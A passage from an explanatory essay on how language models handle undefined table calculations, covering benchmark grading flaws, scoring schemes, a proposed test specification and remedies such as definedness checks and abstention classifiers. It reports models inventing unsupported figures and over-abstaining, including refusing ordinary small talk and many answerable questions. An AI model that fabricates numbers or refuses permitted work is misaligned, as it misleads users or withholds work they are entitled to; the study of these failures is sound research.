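| "I cannot answer that." | Pass | Fail | A bare abstention |

The best reply fails under both graders, and the keyword list passes one that gives the user an invented percentage.

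Many text-to-SQL benchmarks use execution match, which accepts the model's query if it returns the same result as the reference query. This works badly when the result is empty. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, warn that two completely different queries can return the same empty set. For example, SQLite, a common database program, returns NULL for a division by zero, so the reference query for South's growth returns NULL. A query for East's growth also returns NULL, because East's revenue is missing, so a model that looked up the wrong region would pass.

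PostgreSQL leads to the opposite grading mistake. A query that translates the question directly makes the database stop with an error, and Xu and colleagues, like Spider and BIRD, score errors as zero. The grade for the same query therefore depends on which database program runs it.

Pihulski and colleagues' grader makes a lucky match even more likely, because it extracts up to ten queries from each reply and accepts the reply if any of them matches. For each of the 1,571 averages over no rows, a reply passes if any extracted query takes an average, sum, minimum or maximum and selects no rows.

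Execution match can also reject good answers. In Lageweg and colleagues' tests on Dutch government statistics, between 17% and 53% of the questions, depending on the run, got a query that selected exactly the right data and returned the right values but failed even a lenient version of the match. Usually only the columns differed. Their benchmark also uses the recorded units to reject meaningless calculations, such as adding a weight to an amount of money, and this check doesn't depend on the expected result. A similar rule could flag any query that replaces a zero divisor with a default value.

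Execution match doesn't check what the model tells the user, so a person or another language model has to judge whether a reply reports that the number is undefined. Xu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to decide whether an explanation mentioned the open choice, without telling it which model had written the reply. Its verdicts look sensible, since when a reply gave both readings, it credited the reply with mentioning the choice at least 96% of the time. Sorting failures into causes went less well. Opus and GPT-6 Sol agreed on the cause for only 53% of the questions, and GPT-6 Sol attributed 35 of them to an open choice, against 16 for Opus. A judge therefore seems more reliable when given one narrow question than a long list of categories. It also needs to be told that South's base is 0, or it may make the same mistake as the model it is grading.

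### When the answer key picks one reading

No grading method can correct a bad answer key. BIRD has one reference answer for each question, even where the wording allows two. Xu and colleagues found 664 BIRD questions that leave a choice open, and for 156 of them (23%) the other choice changes the answer. One of these questions is how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference answer is 2,260, which is the number of transactions, but counting each account once gives 55.

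The researchers then tested the four models on 79 questions, having confirmed that both readings of each were valid. Against BIRD's key, 236 answers were wrong, but 99 of these were correct under the other reading. Accepting both readings raised accuracy from 25% to 57%.

Whether a number exists can also depend on how the question is read. "The average growth of North and South" might mean the mean of their two growth rates, which is undefined because South has no growth rate, or the growth of their combined revenue, which is 62.5%. If the answer key lists only 62.5%, a model would fail for correctly saying that one of the two rates doesn't exist.

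A LiveBench item asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is the square root of their product. The product is −80, which has no square root among the real numbers. With complex numbers, which include i, the square root of −1, the result is 4i√5. LiveBench's answer key gives the complex answer without stating that complex numbers are allowed. JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge replies, copied the item and counts "undefined" as the worse reply.

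*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) classifies this item as subjective rather than mislabelled, because both answers are defensible. That seems right for the item as written, but adding "over the real numbers" to the question would make "undefined" the only correct answer.

One study used a statistical method from psychological testing to flag benchmark items where stronger models agreed with the answer key less often than weaker ones. It covered 114 models and about 21,000 items. GPT-5.4 labeled 81% of the flagged items as wrong or having no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Some keys reward a model for accepting a false premise. For the question "Why should white clouds not be allowed near schools?", the correct answer in the key is a vague statement about school safety, not a reply that calls the premise nonsense. Every general-purpose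 model in the study disagreed with that key.

The same method could harm a good test of undefined requests. If strong models tended to agree on a plausible percentage for South, the answer key's "undefined" would look like a mistake. Land and Bikel acknowledge that answers alone can't distinguish a wrong key from a tempting wrong answer, and they recommend reviewing flagged items rather than relabelling them automatically, which for South would only require checking the divisor.

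### What a single score conceals

Designers who worry about invented answers often subtract points for them. Lee and colleagues score each question in TrustSQL as follows, where c is a penalty that the designer chooses:

| Question | Correct query | Wrong query | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 1 | −c | 0 |
| Infeasible | Not possible | −c | 1 |

The final score is the average over all N questions. If C is the number of correct queries, A the number of correct abstentions and E the number of wrong queries of either kind, then

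score = (C + A − cE) / N.

With c = 0, errors carry no penalty. With c = 10, one error cancels ten correct replies, so under the threshold rule for guessing, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. With c = N, a single error makes the score negative.

Half of TrustSQL's test questions are infeasible, so a program that always abstains scores 50% whatever the penalty for errors. Many of the 2024 systems tested scored lower. On questions about flights, one that combined GPT-3.5 with a question filter scored 88.9% without a penalty and −2.5% with a penalty of 10, which implies that about 9% of its replies were errors. Another system scored 50.1% on a different set by answering one question correctly and abstaining on all the others.

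The score for always abstaining depends on the mix of questions. Undefined requests are probably rare in practice, so a realistic test of 1,000 questions about tables might include 30 of them. A model that answers the 970 defined questions correctly and invents answers to the other 30 is 97% accurate.

By comparison, a model that checks whether the number is defined gives 945 right numbers and 15 wrong ones on the defined questions, and wrongly calls 10 undefined. Of the undefined questions, it correctly reports 24 as undefined, replies "I don't know" to 4 and invents numbers for 2. The table also includes two programs that each give the same reply to every question.

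| | Never checks | Checks | Always "undefined" | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 96.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Score with c = 10 | 67.0% | 80.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Undefined: correct reports | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Undefined: bare abstentions | 0% | 13% | 0% | 100% |
| Undefined: unsupported numbers | 100% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Defined: right numbers | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
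| Defined: false rejections | 0% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Defined: needless abstentions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The model that invents a value for every undefined case scores slightly higher on accuracy than the one that reports most of those cases as undefined. The penalized score reverses that order, but it gives 3% both to a program that calls everything undefined and to one that always abstains, because the formula counts a report of "undefined" as an abstention. The separate rates show how each of the four behaves.

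They also stay the same when the mix of questions changes, unlike other measures. Of the 34 "undefined" answers from the model that checks, 24 (71%) were correct. On a test with 500 undefined and 500 defined questions, about 99% of its "undefined" answers would be correct. A user with few undefined requests would find these answers much less reliable than the balanced test suggests.

Thirty undefined questions are too few for a precise estimate. If a model answers 24 of 30 correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. With 240 of 300, it narrows to about 75% to 84%.

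### A test specification for undefined requests

The design below applies these points to tables. It would need 300 tables and 1,800 questions for the main run.

1. **Operations.** Use six calculations that can fail in ordinary arithmetic: growth from a base of zero, a ratio with a total of zero underneath, the mean of an empty selection, a weighted mean whose weights are all zero, the sample standard deviation of a single value, and the correlation with a column that never changes. Leave out sums over no rows, because software conventions disagree about them.

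2. **Tables.** Build 50 tables for each operation, from a few rows to several thousand, with invented companies so that no model can remember the figures.

3. **Versions.** Make six versions of each table and keep the question the same. For South's growth they would be:

| Version | South's Q1 and Q2 revenue | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Defined | 30 and 45 | 50% |
| Undefined | 0 and 45 | No growth rate exists, because Q1 revenue was 0 |
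| Unknown | NULL and 45 | Q1 revenue is not recorded |
| Zero as the answer | 45 and 45 | 0% |
| Irrelevant zero | 30 and 45, with a 0 in North's row | 50% |
| Harder to find | 30 and 45, on separate sheets | 50% |

4. **Conventions.** Attach the same notes to every version. They state the formula, say that calculations use real numbers, and explain that 0 means a true zero and a blank means that nobody has recorded the figure. This rules out disputes over the midpoint formula or late sales reports, and gives no hint about which version the model has received.

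5. **Main run.** Put the whole table in the prompt where it fits, ask the question plainly and let the model reply in its own words. Don't mention possible problems.

6. **Further runs.** Change one condition at a time on a sample of the tables. Add a warning, require a number, allow null, or offer a list of options with and without "undefined". Report the runs that require a number separately, because a model can't give a correct report there. In another run, have the model query a database, name the database software, and keep both the query and the final message to the user.

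7. **Grading.** Give two model judges from different developers the correct reply and the reason for it, but not the name of the model under test. They sort each reply into one of six categories: right number, wrong or unsupported number, "no value exists" with the right reason, "no value exists" without it, "not recorded", and bare abstention. "Roughly 45%" counts as an unsupported number. "No growth rate exists, but revenue rose by 45" counts as a correct report. People settle disagreements and check a random tenth of the rest.

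8. **Results.** For the undefined version, give the shares of correct reports, bare abstentions and unsupported numbers, along with the share of replies that wrongly blame missing data. For the four versions with a numerical answer, give the share of false rejections. For the unknown version, count how often the model says that no value exists, which would send the user away from a figure that somebody could still find.

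9. **Paired results.** Repeat the rates for the undefined version using only the tables where the model got the defined version right, so that poor table reading doesn't count as a failure to report. Also give the share of tables where the model got both versions right. A program that always gives a number scores zero on this measure, as does one that always says "undefined". The six versions of a table aren't independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tables rather than single questions.

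## What makes models report undefined requests more reliably?

The most dependable remedy for South's growth rate is ordinary code that catches the division by zero, which doesn't require a better model. Other remedies change the design of the system around the model, stop the model when its confidence is low, retrain it or change the form of its answers. Most of the measured gains are on questions with missing information, and in most cases the model also leaves more valid questions unanswered. Warnings in the prompt and steering both have this effect. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one steering direction raised abstention to between 88% and 98% on questions that call for it, but also to between 64% and 90% on small talk such as "Hey man, what's up?"

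### Checking before computing

A definedness check tests whether a calculation has a result before running it. For the sales table, five steps are enough:

1. Write out the formula and match each quantity in it to a column. If a quantity has no column, stop and name it.
2. Apply the filter and count the rows. If there are none, stop, because a mean or a ratio over no rows doesn't exist.
3. Look at the divisor. If it is 0, stop, because no value exists. If it is blank, stop and say that the figure is missing and that the result may not exist at all.
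4. Look at the other cells in the formula. If one is blank, stop and say which.
5. Compute.

| Step | South's growth | North's profit margin | East's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Columns | Q1 and Q2 revenue | No column for costs: stop | Q1 and Q2 revenue |
| 2. Rows | 1 | | 1 |
| 3. Divisor | 0: stop | | 80 |
| 4. Other cells | | | Q2 revenue is blank: stop |
| Reply | No growth rate exists, because Q1 revenue was 0 | The table has no costs | Q2 revenue is not recorded |

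The program has to check the divisor before the other cells. If a region had 0 in Q1, the divisor, and a blank in Q2, a program that looked for blanks first would send someone to find the Q2 figure, even though the result would be undefined with any figure there.

Steps 3 and 4 take a few lines of SQL:

```sql
SELECT region,
       CASE WHEN q1_revenue = 0     THEN 'undefined: Q1 revenue is 0'
            WHEN q1_revenue IS NULL THEN 'Q1 revenue not recorded'
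            WHEN q2_revenue IS NULL THEN 'Q2 revenue not recorded'
            ELSE 'defined' END AS status,
       100.0 * (q2_revenue - q1_revenue)
             / NULLIF(q1_revenue, 0) AS growth_pct
FROM sales;
```

The query returns 25 and "defined" for North. For South and East it returns NULL with a different reason for each, a distinction that NULL alone would not show.

Other operations, such as standard deviations and correlations, need their own tests. A program could read a model's query, list its divisions and averages, and add the right test to each. Rounding errors can also make a test for zero fail. In the binary arithmetic most programs use, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 0.00000000000000006 rather than 0, so a divisor calculated this way passes the test and produces an enormous percentage. Exact decimal types, which databases offer for money, avoid this.

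Code can handle steps 2 to 4 once somebody has fixed the formula and the columns, but step 1 depends on what the columns mean. The query that presented 20% as North's profit margin would pass every later test, because it divides by Q2 revenue, which is 150 rather than 0. A person or model has to recognise that first-quarter revenue is not a cost. A data type check won't catch the error, because both are amounts of money. Judgement is also needed when the filter finds no rows, since the user may have typed "Rome" where the database has "Roma", and when a 0 might stand for a late report.

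The check therefore removes most of the risk for South but little of it for North's margin. No one seems to have published measurements of how much the check reduces unsupported numbers in practice.

### Keeping the model away from the number

A more drastic approach is to limit what the model can affect. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes letting a component that can make things up influence which question a system answers, but never which value it returns. The proposal draws on a sales-reporting system that Wu led at Apple and that ran for about two years.

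Wu divides such a system into a shell, where a language model may work, and a kernel, where it may not. A question passes through them like this:

1. In the shell, a model picks out what the user has specified, such as a product and a city, and asks for whatever is missing.
2. The kernel looks for a matching template in a fixed set. The Apple system had a few thousand, such as one for the sales of a product family by type of store in a city. If nothing matches, the system declines and suggests questions it can answer.
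3. The system restates the matched question in ordinary language, and the user confirms it.
4. The kernel turns the confirmed question into a query, always the same query for the same question, and the database computes the result.
5. The shell puts the result into a sentence.

Wu calls this structural abstention. The system declines because it has no way to express the request, so it doesn't need to estimate its own confidence. With statistical abstention, the system instead produces a candidate answer and then estimates whether to trust it.

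In Wu's main example, a user asks for sales at "premium-tier" and "standard authorized" stores in one city. Some stores belong to both groups, so adding the two totals would count those stores twice. The system asks the user to take one group at a time. A total that counts each store once does exist, so the request is closer to an ambiguous one, although Wu describes it as having no correct answer.

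Structural abstention works well for North's profit margin. Nobody who knows the database would write a profit template for a table without costs, so the system would decline. Structural abstention does not help with South's growth. A template for growth between two quarters fits South as well as North, the user confirms the question, and the query divides by zero. This happens because the kernel accepts or declines a question based on its form, before anything reads the data. The problem is easy to fix in this design, because whoever writes a template already has to specify the table and the calculation. They could also specify when the calculation has no result, and the definedness check would then run every time.

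#### What the reliability costs

A fixed set of templates covers only the questions that somebody anticipated. Suppose a system without templates answers every question and gets 85% right, a figure Wu uses for illustration. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a declined question scores 0, the system averages 0.85 − 2 × 0.15, or 0.55 points per question. A template system that makes no mistakes gets the same average by answering 55% of questions and declining the rest. With a larger penalty for errors, it could decline even more and still score higher than the other system.

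Wu gives three conditions for accepting the trade: users can't or won't inspect the query, their questions keep taking the same few forms, and a wrong figure does more harm than a delay. None of these applies to an analyst who reads SQL and is investigating an anomaly in familiar data, with each question depending on the last answer. Wu recommends an ordinary model-written query for that analyst.

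The evidence is thin. Wu publishes no accuracy figures and did not measure how often the system answered, asked for more detail or declined. Wu also acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim, that users notice a refusal more readily than a wrong number. A faulty template would still return wrong values without warning.

Apple's system later moved to a design in which a model looks up names and dates and then writes the query. Wu sees this as support for the principle because the database still did the arithmetic. But the model influences the value by writing the query. If it used revenue in place of cost, the database would compute the wrong number. Wu's own comparison lists "fluent wrong answer" as the way this design fails. It seems safer to combine the two approaches, as Wu also suggests, by using a template where one fits and a model-written query, marked as less reliable,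 where none does.

### Stopping when confidence is low

Several groups have instead tried to detect when a model is likely to be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, study schema linking, the step where a model lists the tables and columns a query will need. They found that the model's token probabilities were close to 1 whether its choice was right or wrong, so they couldn't be used to detect errors. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers on the model's hidden states to recognize a *branching point*, the first token where the list differs from the correct one. When the classifiers detect a branching point, the system stops or asks a person whether the table is relevant.

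The method has a statistical guarantee from a technique called conformal prediction. The developers choose an error level, here 10%, and set aside tokens whose correct labels they know. They then set a cutoff for each classifier so that the labels it does not rule out include the correct one for at least 90% of those tokens. If new tokens resemble these, the 90% also holds for them on average. Combining five classifiers by a form of majority vote weakens the guarantee to 80%.

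The guarantee is weaker than it may seem because it averages over all tokens, most of which are correct. If one token in 50 were a branching point, a detector that never gave a warning would be right 98% of the time and would satisfy the guarantee. In practice the detector did much better, and the share of branching points it caught stayed above the guaranteed level. The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the old ones, which may stop being true when a company changes its database. A variant for that situation gives a looser bound.

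On BIRD, the model alone chose the wrong tables for about 20 of every 100 questions. With abstention, it stopped on 19 of those 20, but also on 13 that it would have got right. It answered the remaining 68 with 98.9% accuracy. When a second model reviewed each abstention, needless ones fell to 2 in 100, but the system caught only about half the errors. Asking a person worked better. With human help on tables and columns, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote correct queries for 64.7% of the questions, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method using the same model. Students with no SQL experience could answer most of the system's questions about which tables were relevant.

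#### Confident and undefined

These questions all had answers. For South's growth, the right query is obvious. It uses the Q1 and Q2 revenue columns, and a model that lists them has made no mistake. There is therefore no branching point to detect, and the guarantee can hold even though the request is undefined, because this kind of confidence is about whether the model has chosen the right query.

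Related work supports this. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) scores each query by the model's confidence in its least certain token and rejects queries that score too low. On questions about hospital records, some of them unanswerable, this caught 92% of one model's errors and reduced its share of correct queries from 71% to 63%. On unfamiliar databases, it caught 98% of the errors of a system built on GPT-4, but correct queries fell from 77% to 19%. The method was better at catching questions unrelated to the database than wrong queries for relevant questions, where the models tended to be confident. It may therefore miss a question about South's growth, which is relevant to the table.

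Asking a model how sure it is helps even less. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, tested four models that are now old. On BIRD, stated confidence separated right queries from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.63, only slightly better than guessing. The best method reached 0.78 to 0.83 by averaging the probabilities of the tokens that matter most in a query, such as column names. Another method generated several queries, ran them and measured how often the results agreed. For South, ten queries that all default to 0 when the divisor is zero would get a perfect score because their results agree.

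A classifier trained specifically on unanswerable questions avoids some of these problems. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attaches one to a middle layer of a model. The classifier reads the hidden states for the question and schema before the model writes any SQL. It needs about 300 labelled examples and ten minutes of training, and adds 2 milliseconds per question. Its average F1 score over four benchmarks was about 88%. On one of them, it caught 99.8% of the questions it should have refused, but only 77% of its refusals were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 85% imply that it also refused about 30% of the answerable questions. Ren and colleagues recommend retraining it for each new setting.

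The classifier's errors include columns that are close in meaning but wrong, such as revenue when the question is about gross profit. North's margin is almost exactly this kind of case. The classifier also uses only the question and the schema, so it cannot detect South's zero.

### Training on questions without answers

Standard training for text-to-SQL gives a model little reason to report that a number doesn't exist. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes three common kinds of reward for reinforcement learning, all based on a reference query. The simplest gives 1 point if the model's query returns the same result as the reference query and 0 otherwise. North's margin has no correct query, so it can't appear in such training. South's growth can appear, but the reward depends on the query's output, and the model gets no reward for telling the user what a NULL means.

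The evidence from mathematics is better. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of competition problems with unanswerable versions in their 2025 experiment, abstention rose sharply in three of four models. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems stayed the same for three models and fell by 3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but on a 2023 American contest it fell by 3 to 10 points. That contest has only 40 problems, and the largest drop was in the smallest model, which had barely learned to abstain on unanswerable mathematics. Needless abstention therefore probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

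Faulty training data may explain some of it. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and when two of the researchers reviewed a sample, they judged about 87% to be correct. Presumably some of the rest still had answers, and training rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" to them. Undefined requests in tables avoid this problem, because a program can set the base to 0, which guarantees that the growth rate is undefined.

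The reward can also discourage false rejections directly. Liang and colleagues used these points to train a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Question | Reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct answer | 1 |
| Sound | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Sound | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", wrong reason | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", right reason | 1 |

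Suppose the model solves sound problems 90% of the time, and let u be its estimate of the chance that a given problem is unanswerable. Answering earns 0.9(1 − u) on average. Abstaining with the right reason earns u − (1 − u), which is more only when u is above about 66%. If the model can't identify the reason, the threshold rises to about 86%. Without the penalty for needless abstention, the threshold for abstaining with the right reason would be 47%. Liang and colleagues report that the model kept its performance on sound questions and handled unanswerable ones about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. The reward alone doesn't account for this result, because about 30% of the reinforcement-learning questions were unanswerable and the model had first been trained on 4,600 worked examples.

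Some rewards for abstaining could teach models to treat hard questions and undefined ones alike. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, sets the reward for abstaining according to how often the model fails on each question. Before an adjustment for each batch, abstaining earns 0.1 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time and 0.95 on one it never gets right. That makes sense for hard questions. But if the model failed equally often on a growth rate whose inputs are scattered over ten sheets and on a growth rate from zero, abstaining would earn the same reward on both, even though only the first has an answer.

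None of these experiments trained a model on undefined quantities in tables, and all of them rewarded withholding an answer. For South, saying that no growth rate exists should earn more than "I don't know." The table with points for the right reason would be easy to adapt, since the reason is in a cell that a program can look up.

### A result that can hold a reason

A correct report can still get lost on its way to the user if the software passes on only a number or a blank. A better result type holds either a number or the reason there isn't one:

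```json
{
  "quantity": "South growth, Q1 to Q2",
  "status": "undefined",
  "value": null,
  "reason": "Q1 revenue is 0",
  "related": {"quantity": "change in revenue", "value": 45}
}
```

Wu's kernel has a similar rule for matching questions, which requires it to return either a question or an explicit failure. The rule needs to cover values too, because South's question matches and only the division fails. In programming languages with suitable types, the compiler can reject code that uses the result as a number without first checking its status.

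What the rest of the software should do depends on the reason:

| Status | Try again? | In an average over regions | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | No need | Include it | 25% |
| Undefined | No | Leave it out and say so | No rate: Q1 revenue was 0 |
| Not recorded | When the figure arrives | Leave it out, or use a labelled estimate | Q2 revenue missing |
| No such column | When someone adds the data | Stop and ask | Table has no costs |
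| In conflict | When someone chooses a source | Stop and ask | 25% or 37.5% |

No status should become 0 at any step. With the current data, the average growth rate is 25%, based on one region out of three. If East's revenue later arrives as 80, the average becomes 12.5% over two regions, and South is still excluded.

Rankings can also go wrong when some regions have no growth rate. PostgreSQL treats NULL as larger than any number when it sorts, so a list of regions from fastest to slowest growth puts South and East above North unless the query specifies otherwise. pandas puts South first because it calculates South's growth as infinite. Software that reads the status can rank the regions that have a rate and list the others below, with the reason each has no rate.

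Code should set the status from the definedness check, because models often don't return null even when they have that option, as in *PremiseSQL*. The model then only has to put the status into words, and a program can withhold any message that gives South a growth percentage.
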